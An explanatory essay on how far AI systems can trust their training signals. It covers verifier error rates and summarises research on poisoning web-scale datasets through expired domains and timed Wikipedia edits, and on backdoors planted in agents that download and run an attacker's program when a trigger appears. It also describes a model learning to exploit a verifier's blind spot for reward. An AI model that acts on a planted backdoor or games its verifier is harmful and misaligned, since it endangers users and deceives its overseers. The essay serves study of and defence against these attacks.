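# Verifiable Signals and the Reliability of What AI Systems Learn under Attack

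## What counts as a verifiable signal, and what it means for a machine to know something

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that someone wrote out. A modern language model, for example, is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until the outputs fit the material its developers supply. Much of that material comes from people the developers do not know, some of whom would gain if the model behaved in a particular way. The study of learning under these conditions draws on computer security, statistics, cryptography and the philosophy of knowledge.

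A signal is anything that a learner updates on or answers from. Signals reach a language model in a fairly fixed order. Pretraining text comes first and is by far the largest part, with trillions of words, mostly from the public web, on which the model practises predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Training scores only the prediction, so a false sentence trains the model in the same way as a true one. Fine-tuning examples come next, each pairing a request with a good reply written by hired people or by another model. Human ratings follow. People pick the better of two replies, and developers typically fit a second model to those choices and train the first to score well with it. For tasks such as arithmetic and programming, developers can replace the raters with a program that checks each answer and gives a reward automatically, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable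 rewards (RLVR). Retrieved documents come last, after training, when a search tool gives the model web pages or company files to answer from. These don't change the model's parameters, but whoever wrote a page can affect the answer the same day.

### Verifiers and their two errors

A verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects a signal or an answer. A program, a person or another model can carry it out. The verifier errs when it accepts something wrong (an accepted error, or false positive) or rejects something right (a false negative). The false positive rate, α, is the probability that the verifier accepts an answer given that the answer is wrong. The false negative rate, β, is the probability that it rejects an answer given that the answer is right. Knowing only one of these rates is nearly useless, because a verifier that accepts everything has β = 0 and one that rejects everything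 has α = 0.

How far to trust an accepted answer depends on how often the model is right, as well as on the verifier's two error rates. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 hard questions and gets 100 right, and the verifier passes 5% of wrong answers (α) and rejects 10% of right ones (β). It passes 90 right answers and 45 wrong ones, so a third of the answers it passes are wrong. On easy questions, where the model gets 900 of 1,000 right, the same verifier passes 810 right answers and 5 wrong ones.

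This arithmetic assumes that wrong answers are produced without regard to the verifier, but an attacker can keep trying until one is accepted. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in twenty attempts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and an attacker who learns from each rejection should do better. A false positive is also usually more harmful than a false negative, because the wrong answer is then used in training or given to a user as if it were correct. A false negative wastes a correct answer, but a verifier that keeps rejecting correct answers in an unfamiliar form will also train the model to stop giving them.

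### Authenticity, computation and truth

A signal is verifiable if people can check some property of it without trusting whoever supplied it. That property may be authenticity, correct computation or truth, so the word "verified" alone does not specify which one the verifier checked. A signal is authentic if a certain party sent it and nobody has altered it since. It is correctly computed if a stated program, run on a stated input, produced it. It is true if its content matches the world. None of these properties guarantees the others. People sign false statements, a spreadsheet can correctly add up invented figures, and an anonymous note that ten people have copied by hand may be true.

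Suppose a thermometer at an airport weather station takes a reading every minute, a chip in the housing signs each reading with a secret key, and a program publishes the highest of the day's 1,440 readings. One evening somebody warms the thermometer by hand for a few minutes, and the published maximum goes from 18°C to 22°C. The signature is valid and correctly shows that the reading came from that station and wasn't altered in transit. The computation is also correct, and anyone who reruns the program on the signed readings will get 22°C. The reading is even accurate in one sense, since the thermometer itself was that warm. But the air at the airport never reached 22°C. The error arises when readers treat the thermometer's temperature as the air temperature, as they all do, and the signature can't verify that the two match.

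French police have been investigating suspected tampering with the official weather device at Charles de Gaulle Airport. According to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), a trader on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, staked $119 that the temperature in Paris on 15 April 2026 would pass the equivalent of 64°F. The device recorded a spike, and the trader made $21,398. Most accounts mention a hair dryer or a cigarette lighter, but these are guesses from online forums. When the story broke, the authorities had not established what happened.

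The station's own readings supplied only some of the grounds for suspicion. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the jump. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that technicians from Météo-France, the national weather service, examined the sensor data and inspected the station before the agency complained to the airport police. The agency's statement in Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (2026) refers to "physical findings on one of our instruments". Comparing stations and inspecting the site help test whether the readings were true, which a signature on them would not have done. Polymarket has since switched to a device at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, which helps only to the extent that the new device is harder to tamper with.

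Security engineers use the word "integrity" in a narrow and a wider sense, which can cause confusion. In the narrow sense, it means that nobody has modified the data without permission. *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, an April 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer on Schneier on Security, extends the term to cover accuracy at the moment of collection. It compares AI systems with scientific instruments, which need calibration to keep their readings tied to what they measure. A learning system needs data with integrity in the wider sense, but this is much harder to provide, and a vendor who promises "data integrity" may well be offering only the narrow kind.

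### Where checking is cheaper than producing

Verification is most attractive when it takes less work than producing the answer. The standard example is factorisation. Finding the two primes whose product is 8,051 by trial division means trying 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on up to 83, the twenty-third prime. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication and a quick test that both numbers are prime. The gap widens as the numbers grow. At six hundred digits, a computer still does the multiplication in a tiny fraction of a second, but the search takes enormously longer by every published method for ordinary computers. Complexity theorists group such problems in the class NP, where, whenever the answer is yes, there is a short certificate that a program can check in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. The check is the same whoever supplies the certificate,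 so a factorisation from a known liar is as good as one from a mathematician. This is perhaps the clearest example of being able to verify that an answer is true without authenticating its source.

Formal proofs work similarly. A proof may take years to find, but once someone has written it in a language such as Lean, a program can check that each line follows from earlier ones by the permitted rules. The program certifies only the formal statement, so a person still has to judge whether that statement expresses the intended theorem. Tests give an even weaker guarantee for computer programs. Running a program against a hundred tests is quick, but passing shows only that it behaves properly on those inputs, and a program that merely stored the expected outputs would pass too.

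Outside mathematics and code, the advantage of checking an answer over producing one often shrinks, and sometimes it reverses. To check a historian's claim about what a minister knew in 1938, a reviewer has to read much the same archive as the historian did, and the decisive paper may have been destroyed. A medical example of the reversal is BenevolentAI, which Durán (2025) discusses in *Beyond transparency*. The system searched biomedical databases and research papers and proposed baricitinib, a rheumatoid arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. A graph of the relations in its data shows that the drug inhibits an enzyme that helps the virus enter cells. The graph makes the proposal intelligible, but trials are needed to find out whether patients who take the drug do better, and they take months and cost far more than the search. Durán also notes that the phenomena an algorithm describes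 are often too distant in time or space for anyone validating it to observe.

Forecasts are easy to check, but only once the outcome is known. Anybody can compare last week's prediction with last week's weather, but a learner that needs a reward today cannot wait ten years for an outcome. Whoever trains it will be tempted to reward something available sooner, such as an expert's opinion of the forecast. The Paris bet shows another difficulty. Polymarket was using an official record to settle forecasts, in effect as its verifier, and once money depended on that record, somebody had a reason to interfere with it.

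### What it means for a machine to know

Engineers can mostly set aside the dispute over whether a machine can know anything in the full sense. For practical purposes, a system knows a fact if it answers correctly, answers consistently across different phrasings, and does both for reasons that depend on the fact being true. Each condition rules out cases that the other two allow.

Much research has gone no further than a common test that credits a model with knowledge if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining Knowledge* that a model may pass this test and still answer Hamburg when the question is worded differently. They also asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals do not lay eggs and platypuses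 do, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. The model did not know that platypuses are mammals under a strict definition, which requires a known proposition to fit with everything else the system believes. It did know this under a looser definition, which requires only that the belief mostly lead to correct predictions on related matters. The looser standard seems more usable, if only because few people would meet the strict one.

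Tampering can violate the condition about reasons. This condition is close to what Robert Nozick's theory calls sensitivity, which requires that the subject would not have believed the proposition if it had been false. Suppose a firm plants a thousand web pages praising its own product, a model learns from them to call the product the safest on the market, and the product happens to be the safest. The answer is correct and may be stable, but the pages and the answer would have been the same if the product had been dangerous. This condition is harder to test than correctness. Fierro and colleagues list some partial methods, including tracing an answer back to particular training documents and running experiments that examine the model's internals for the difference between recalling a fact and guessing it.

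Their 2024 survey of 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists, suggests that the larger question is unsettled. Only 11% of the philosophers and 34% of the computer scientists said that language models know things now, while 24% and 55% said that such models could in theory. Better models may not have changed these views much, since the disagreement was partly over what "know" means.

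Reliabilism is the philosophical theory of knowledge that suits machines best, since it doesn't depend on an inner life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) traces its main form to a 1979 paper by Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified when the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. People often shorten this to the claim that a belief is knowledge when a reliable process produced it, but in Goldman's version reliability gives justification, and knowledge requires at least that the belief also be true. He left the required share of true beliefs vague, saying it was well above half but not necessarily all. David Armstrong, an earlier writer in the same spirit, compared a belief that amounts to knowledge with the reading of a reliable thermometer. The comparison is apt but awkward after the Paris case, because the airport thermometer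 may have been reliable by any ordinary measure over years when nobody stood to gain from a wrong reading.

Reliability is hard to measure because it depends on the range of cases considered. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) explains that developers usually estimate a model's true risk, the error it will make in use, from its empirical risk, the error it makes on data they already have. The estimate fails if the world changes or if the model has learned an accidental pattern in the data. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, gives examples from image recognition. A model that identified vehicles perfectly in their typical positions got 97% of possible poses wrong, mistaking an overturned school bus for a snowplow. Small changes to a picture of a yellow bus led a system to label it an ostrich. Buijsman concludes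 that such systems are reliable over the inputs people use them on but unreliable over all possible inputs. He proposes measuring reliability over a narrower range that depends on the content of the belief and on similarity to the input at hand.

That is sensible for overturned buses, which are rare, but it is less reassuring against an adversary. Let R(P) be the share of correct outputs when inputs follow the ordinary distribution P, and suppose R(P) is 99%. An attacker does not draw inputs from P. If the attacker can find inputs on which the system errs and submit only those, every output will be wrong, even though R(P) is still 99%. Similarity is also a doubtful safeguard, because an adversarial picture may differ from an ordinary one by a few pixels. An attacker who can tamper with training does not need to look for errors, because they can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears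 only when the input contains a particular trigger. The backdoor leaves R(P) unchanged, since the developers' test data do not contain the trigger.

Philosophers have debated a milder version of this problem. Humphreys holds that an algorithm that makes rare but egregious errors should not count as reliable, however often it succeeds. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* defends the opposing view, that reliability depends on how often the algorithm succeeds. This defence has some force when errors are random, since people do rely on instruments that occasionally fail badly, but it is much weaker when someone chooses when the errors happen.

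Durán's own version, computational reliabilism, requires grounds beyond accuracy scores, among them formal methods, expert competence and the scrutiny of a scientific community. These take longer to produce than a score and are probably harder to fake. One of his examples is a 2016 classifier by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang that sorted some 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals with a reported accuracy of about 95%. When they retrained it on random labels, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network was detecting something real in the pictures. Durán denies that this justifies believing that a person is a criminal because of their face, and adds that developers can manufacture high accuracy by choosing the data and tuning the settings.

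Whatever the grounds are, they must come from outside the thing being tested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Jonathan Vogel's story of Roxanne, a driver who trusts her fuel gauge without ever having checked it. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right again. After many such readings she decides that the gauge is reliable, even though no reading could have counted against it.

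### Four adversaries

The value of a check depends on who is trying to get past it. The attacker with the least access is an outsider who publishes text, such as a web page, an encyclopedia edit, a code library or a batch of product reviews. Outsiders cannot choose what a developer collects and may never learn whether their material was included, but publishing is easy and they have plenty of time. Checking authenticity is a weak defence here because an outsider can sign the page with their own genuine key. It helps only someone who has already decided which publishers to believe. The Paris trader, if the suspicion is correct, was also an outsider, but one who altered what a working instrument picked up rather than publishing text.

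A contributor is someone with an account and a role, such as a hired rater, a volunteer who uploads a dataset, or a user who clicks on a thumbs-up. Contributors control labels and preferences as well as text, so a few of them can mark bad answers as good. Their data arrive by the proper route with the proper credentials, so a developer has to look at the content to catch those who do this, by comparing contributors with one another or with a trusted set, which is a small collection of carefully checked items.

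The company that trains or runs a model for others can also be the adversary. It can train on undeclared data, plant a backdoor, or charge for a large model while running a small one. A customer who sees only outputs can seldom tell from spot checks which program produced them. Proofs and attestations of correct computation address this adversary in particular, but the usual reliability figures do not, because the company measures them itself. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* makes the related point that people subject to a model's decisions cannot reasonably evaluate its reliability themselves, and that the task falls to developers and to the authorities who use the model. That arrangement is flawed when the developer is the suspect, because it relies partly on the developer to evaluate its own model.

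The last adversary is the learner itself, when training rewards it for passing a check. The model need not intend any attack, because training makes whatever the verifier accepted more likely next time, right or wrong. If a model gets a tenth of hard questions right, the earlier verifier with α = 5% and β = 10% rewards its honest attempts 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 13.5% of the time. Suppose the verifier also always accepts some type of wrong answer, one so rare in ordinary output that it hardly affected the measured α. That answer earns a reward every time, more than seven times the honest rate, and a training run includes so many attempts that the model needs to produce it only occasionally for training to begin reinforcing it.

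## How poisoned data gets into training and what it does to a model

Spammers were among the first to have a reason to attack a learning system. Spam filters of the early 2000s counted how often each word appeared in junk mail and in wanted mail, and used those counts to score new messages. At a 2004 conference, John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the filter POPFile, showed that a second filter could learn which innocent words to add to a junk message to get it past the first.

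Because spam filters kept learning from the mail they received, words added to a junk message could also change the filter. Suppose "invoice" appears in 50 of a user's 1,000 wanted messages and in 2 of 1,000 junk messages, which makes it good evidence that a message is wanted. A spammer then sends 100 junk messages containing the word, and the user correctly marks each one as junk. The word now appears in 102 of 1,100 junk messages, or 9.3%, against 5% of wanted ones, so the filter starts to treat it as evidence of junk, even in real invoices. This is data poisoning, in which someone adds or alters training data so that the trained model errs or misbehaves the way they want. Checking the labels would not have caught this attack, because every label is correct.

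### Two routes into web-scale data

Most later research assumed that an attacker could alter the training data and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get anything into a web-scale dataset. They found two ways, both of which exploit the delay between one person looking at a page and another training on it.

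The first route is through large datasets of captioned pictures. Because of storage costs, copyright and privacy, curators tend to publish a list of web addresses and captions instead of the pictures themselves. Anyone who wants the dataset downloads the pictures from those addresses, perhaps years later. Meanwhile, some owners stop paying for their domain names, and whoever buys an expired name can serve any picture at the old address, under the old caption. This is called split-view poisoning because the curator and the downloader see different data. The address stays the same, so the downloader can't use it to tell whether the picture has changed.

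At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which contain roughly 400 million and 700 million images, by buying expired domains for $60 a year. When COYO-700M was released in August 2022, about 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains because collecting the list had taken nearly a year. An attacker could have bought those domains for under $1,000 in total. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets in the study later adopted hash lists, which let anyone downloading the data detect changed files, but three datasets released after the paper first came out had none.

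Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anybody still downloaded the old lists. They bought six expired domains for each dataset, answered every request with an error page, and logged the visitors. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To measure the damage without harming anyone, they swapped 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image model on it. The model misclassified the targeted picture in 60% of trials. When they tried instead to get a harmless picture flagged as unsafe, they succeeded more than 90% of the time. They looked for signs of a real attack in two datasets and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a reseller showing advertisements.

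The second route is through Wikipedia. Its editors undo most vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random moment will seldom reach a training set. But developers train on complete copies of the site that Wikipedia publishes on a fixed schedule, and the copying program works through the articles in a predictable order. An attacker who estimates when it will reach a given page can edit that page just beforehand. An editor soon restores the article, but the false version stays in the published copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning and warned Wikipedia before publishing.

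### A count of documents, or a percentage?

Researchers used to state the size of a poisoning attack as a share of the training data, and 0.1% was a typical figure for language models. Even that small share can be a lot of text, because training sets grow with model size. A common rule of thumb calls for 20 tokens (words or word fragments) of pretraining text per parameter. A model with 13 billion parameters would then train on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If attackers needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

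Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on the standard 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and corpus size. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions, and ran every configuration with three random seeds.

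The backdoor was crude, with a trigger meant to make the model produce gibberish. The researchers measured success by perplexity, a score of how unpredictable text is, which is low for ordinary prose and very high for random characters. They regarded a rise of 50 after the trigger as visible damage. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack failed. At 1,680 tokens each, 250 documents total 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens the largest model was trained on, and 0.0035% of the 12 billion in the smallest model's standard amount of training data. The poisoned share fell more than twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, with almost no effect on the result.

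The spam filter example suggests why the number of poisoned examples might matter more than their share of the data. If the user in the earlier example had ten times as much mail, the spammer's 100 messages would bring "invoice" to only 120 of 10,100 junk messages, or 1.2%, and the word would still count in a message's favour. Ordinary mail contains the word, so more ordinary mail dilutes the attack. But if the spammer uses an invented word, it appears only in junk, however much other mail there is. A backdoor trigger is like the invented word because clean text rarely contains it, so training on more clean text does little to make the model unlearn the response. This is only a plausible account of the finding, since a neural network is far more complicated than a table of word counts. If it is right, common triggers should be easier to dilute than rare ones.

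In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues tested a subtler behaviour, a switch from English to German after the trigger. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. A model updates its parameters after each batch of examples, and the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when many of them shared a batch. The researchers suspect that the number of separate updates on poisoned examples matters, but they did not establish this.

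Placing 250 documents on the web is easy, and getting them into a corpus is probably not much harder. The same paper cites an estimate from Carlini and colleagues that well-timed edits could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pretraining corpus. But the experiments were not a complete attack on a real system. The researchers measured two simple behaviours, gibberish and a change of language, during pretraining, before the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When they continued training the Pythia models on clean text alone, the German backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In one case it faded roughly logarithmically, so each further drop took much more clean training than the last.

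### Backdoors in agents that run commands

Many language models now work as agents that type commands into a computer. A backdoor in such an agent could give an attacker control of the machine, which is more serious than making a model produce gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoning the pretraining text alone could plant such a backdoor in an agent whose later training was clean. They trained models of 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, of which 0.1% was poison. The planted behaviour was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's address and runs it. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so the backdoor remains useful long after training ends.

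Every model then went through the usual post-training stages. It was trained first on about 144,000 example replies, half of them about command-line work, and then on about 9,400 pairs of better and worse replies chosen for safety. Finally, it was trained on 200 command-line tasks with automatic rewards, a small-scale use of RLVR. None of the post-training data was poisoned.

The researchers tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent will read it, such as in a support ticket. The other was any file path containing "anthropic", the name of an AI company. Such paths would occur naturally on that company's own machines, so the attacker would need no access after training. The researchers gave each model about 1,000 requests containing the trigger, with 32 attempts at each. The attack success rate is the share of tests in which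 the attacker's command appears, and it depends heavily on how many attempts count as one test. The table gives averages over three training runs, measured after all the clean training.

| Model size | File path, one attempt | File path, at least one of 32 | Rare string, one attempt | Rare string, at least one of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
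| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The 92.7% figure therefore means that the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on nearly all requests. On a single attempt, it did so about half the time. Hu and colleagues defend the more generous count because a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable if the attacker doesn't care which request works, but less so if a particular request has to work, because the successes are concentrated in a few requests. If every request had the same 1.8% chance per attempt with the rare string, about 44% of requests would succeed at least once in 32 attempts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so a small set of requests set off the backdoor repeatedly and most never did.

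Success rose with model size for both triggers, but it varied widely between runs. With the file path, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% on the 32-attempt measure, although they differed only in their random seeds. The three largest models all scored above 87%. With the rare string, the ranges for neighbouring sizes overlap, and the upward trend is less certain.

The way the poisoned documents expressed the rule mattered most in the main experiment. Some were sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Others were ordinary technical prose that mentioned the connection as a fact. At the largest size, the prose gave the 92.7% and the conversations only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose teaches the model a belief, much as researchers have implanted false beliefs with invented documents, while the conversations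 teach a habit that later training on clean conversations overwrites. Whether or not that explanation is right, the version that looks more like normal text worked better, which makes it harder to catch the poison by its odd format.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After all the training, the models poisoned with prose got the first word of a command right 67.2% of the time and the entire command right 11.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the clean model. On requests without a trigger, the fully trained models produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

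The attack weakened sharply with less poison. For the largest model and the rare string, one training run at the full 0.1% gave 20.0% on the 32-attempt measure. A tenth of the poison, 50,000 documents, gave 0.8%, and 2,500 documents gave 1.4%. The slight rise from 0.8% to 1.4% is presumably noise, because each figure comes from a single run. With 250 documents, which had been enough for the gibberish attack, Hu and colleagues got 0% in all five runs across the three model sizes.

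### How count, share and model size fit together

Souly and colleagues found that model size made no difference, while Hu and colleagues found that it made a large one, but their experiments varied different things. Souly and colleagues let the corpus grow with the model, so a fixed number of poisoned documents made up a smaller share of the larger corpora. In the main experiment of Hu and colleagues, only model size changed. Every model trained on the same amount of text, about half a million short documents, with the same poison in it. The results are evidence that the same poison affects larger models more, but they do not establish whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters, because both stayed fixed.

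The two results are compatible if larger models learn more from each poisoned document while their extra clean text dilutes the poison a little, so that the effects roughly cancel. Souly and colleagues suggest something similar. But the dilution can't have been strong in their setting, because a fourfold change in the amount of clean text made little difference to the attack on the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models.

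Some smaller runs by Hu and colleagues roughly test the constant-count idea on the harder behaviour. The three model sizes were trained, in turn, on corpora of 15 billion, 40 billion and 100 billion tokens, each with 50,000 documents containing the rare-string trigger. If the count alone decided the outcome, the success rates should have been similar, but they were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. These results don't refute the idea or support it, because each comes from a single run and the seed alone can change the result severalfold.

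"Near-constant" also describes only how the required number of poisoned documents changes with scale for a given behaviour, and that number differs between behaviours. The 250 documents that produced gibberish in every model contained 420,000 tokens. The 2,500 shorter documents that produced a command for only 1.4% of requests contained a similar number, about 500,000. A model apparently needs much more poisoned data to learn a specific command and keep it through post-training than to learn to produce gibberish when triggered.

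For the harder behaviours, it matters a great deal in practice whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be 10 billion tokens, or 50 million documents of the length that Hu and colleagues used. Few attackers could get that many past a developer, but a well-funded content farm could manage half a million, the number in their experiment. The evidence that success depends on the number is strong for simple behaviours measured straight after pretraining but still thin for behaviours that have to survive post-training, and neither paper trained a model larger than 13 billion parameters.

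### Poisoned ratings and fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining corpora, and outside contractors often supply them. An attacker at this stage has to be a contributor with some kind of access, but each example has more effect on the model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even as the clean data varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found much the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune through a public service. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make the model switch to German in over 80% of triggered tests, whether the whole set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the parameters,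 affected the required number more than the size of the dataset did. Raising it sixteenfold cut that number from 90 to 20.

An attacker can also poison a model less directly, through ratings. A rater who wants to plant a backdoor can mark the harmful reply as the better one whenever a trigger appears in the request. The model that developers fit to the ratings may learn this exception and pass it on to the language model. The poison has to survive two rounds of learning, which is probably some protection, but Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr demonstrated such an attack in 2023. A 2024 benchmark by Fu and colleagues found that attacks on preference data were feasible with several training methods. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of post-training did not vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data, and often reported only the percentage that was poisoned. Those studies therefore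 can't tell us whether collecting ten times as many ratings makes a developer any safer. Replacing the raters with an automatic checker prevents this attack, but an attacker can still poison the tasks and answer keys.

Poisoned training examples of one task can change how a model performs another. *Thought-Transfer*, a January 2026 paper on models that write out their reasoning before answering, describes a programming test in which 200 of 20,000 training examples were altered. The altered examples covered many kinds of program but not web scraping, the collection of data from websites, so a developer who inspected every web-scraping example would have found them all clean. Yet in 98% of web-scraping tests, the trained model's program requested a wrongly named software package. Malicious code published under that name would have run on the machines of people who trusted the program.

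Many companies skip most of this training and start from a model that somebody else has published. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report that Microsoft's security researchers published in November, warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Checkpoints are harder to check than datasets, because a company that downloads one usually gets no training data with it and can inspect only the billions of parameters.

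### Whether filtering and clean training remove the poison

Developers can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that they don't train on raw web text. They discard a large part of every crawl as junk or duplicates, and after pretraining they train the model extensively on material they trust. This later training may undo the effects of any poison the filters miss.

Filtering forces an attacker to publish more poisoned documents. If a filter removes a fraction c of them and the attacker needs k to survive, the attacker has to publish k/(1 − c). For k = 250, that means 2,500 documents if the filter catches 90% and 25,000 if it catches 99%. The filter can also discard some good text by mistake with little effect on the model. A corpus of 260 billion tokens contains about 155 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, so wrongly discarding 1% of them would remove about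 1.5 million. However, c is not fixed, because many developers publish their filtering methods and an attacker can rewrite documents until they pass.

Hu and colleagues argue that filters would need to catch nearly all of the poison, but their own results suggest that a weaker filter might be enough against their attack. Removing nine tenths of the poisoned documents cut the rare-string success rate from 20.0% to 0.8%, and a filter with c = 0.9 would have had about the same effect. Their documents also shared one fixed command with one web address, and an unfamiliar address that appears in half a million pages should be easy to find by counting. Attacks that need few documents and repeat nothing should worry developers more. Filtering by subject would have failed against the web-scraping attack, and Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned a response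 to a prompt that never appeared in its training text.

The evidence on whether later clean training removes a backdoor is mixed. Souly and colleagues gave their German-switching models simulated safety training, with German questions and English answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%, and for Pythia the full training brought it almost to zero. Fine-tuning Llama on 100,000 clean examples after the poison also nearly erased its backdoor. But the file-path backdoor of Hu and colleagues persisted, with a success rate of 92.0% after training on example replies, 91.3% after the safety pairs and 92.7% after the automatic rewards, all on the 32-attempt measure. Before the first of these stages, the average was only 30.2%, because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language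 models at scale* (2026) also cites work by Anthropic, whose researchers deliberately trained backdoors into models and found that a range of safety training methods failed to remove them.

These cases differ partly in whether the clean training dealt with the planted behaviour. The German questions with English answers trained directly against a switch into German, so the model had to unlearn it even though the trigger never appeared. The safety pairs that Hu and colleagues used concern harmful conversation and have nothing to do with downloading a program when a file path contains a certain name. If that is the explanation, clean training works best when the developer can guess what the attacker wanted. But it doesn't explain why harmless requests cleaned up Llama, since they did not train against the backdoor. The order and amount of training must have mattered there. No one has tested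 the file-path backdoor against the extra stage of high-quality text that many developers now insert between pretraining and post-training.

A developer cannot easily tell afterwards whether the cleaning worked. Microsoft describes detection as inherently hard, and a test without the trigger gives the same result whether the backdoor is gone or dormant. Hu and colleagues are more hopeful about checking an agent's actions before they are carried out. To run a program from an unknown address, an agent has to issue a command, whatever prompted it, and a monitor can block the command or ask a person to confirm it. This would catch the attack in their experiments. It would be less effective against a coding agent that slips a subtle flaw into a program. It would do almost nothing about a model that repeats a false statement it has learned, because there is no dangerous action to stop. Researchers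 have made models do this with medical misinformation.

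## What can be learned when part of the data is false

Filters and clean training leave some poisoned data behind, so developers need to know how much false data a learner can tolerate. Computer scientists have been proving theorems about this since the 1980s. The tolerable amount depends mainly on whether the errors are random or someone chooses them.

Random errors do little harm if there is enough data. Suppose a clerk copies a list of yes-or-no labels and flips each one with probability η, whatever the example. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, shows that a rule with true error rate R will then disagree with the copied labels at a rate of η + R(1 − 2η). If η is 30%, a perfect rule disagrees with 30% of the labels, and a rule with 10% error disagrees with 34%. Any two rules keep their order as long as η is below one half, so a learner can pick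 whichever rule fits the copied labels best. It needs more examples to do so, because the errors shrink the gap between the perfect rule and the 10% rule from ten percentage points to four. The number required grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², which is about six times as many here.

An attacker can do more damage by putting all the errors in one place. In the malicious noise model, the attacker can replace a randomly selected set of examples with anything. In the nasty noise model, the attacker also chooses which examples to replace. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, found that how the two models compare depends greatly on whether the learner must cope with every possible distribution of examples or only a fixed one. Adding pages to the web is closer to malicious noise, since the attacker can't remove other people's pages, while buying expired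 domains to replace particular pictures is closer to nasty noise.

### The limit that Kearns and Li proved

*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) gives the basic limit on learning from partly false data. It uses a standard definition of learning, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which requires the learner to reach an error rate below some target ε with high probability, whatever the distribution of examples. Kearns and Li proved that this is impossible if the share of malicious examples is ε/(1 + ε) or more. For a target of 5% error, the limit is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. They roughly interpret the result to mean that a learner needs data with less than about 10% error to be 90% accurate.

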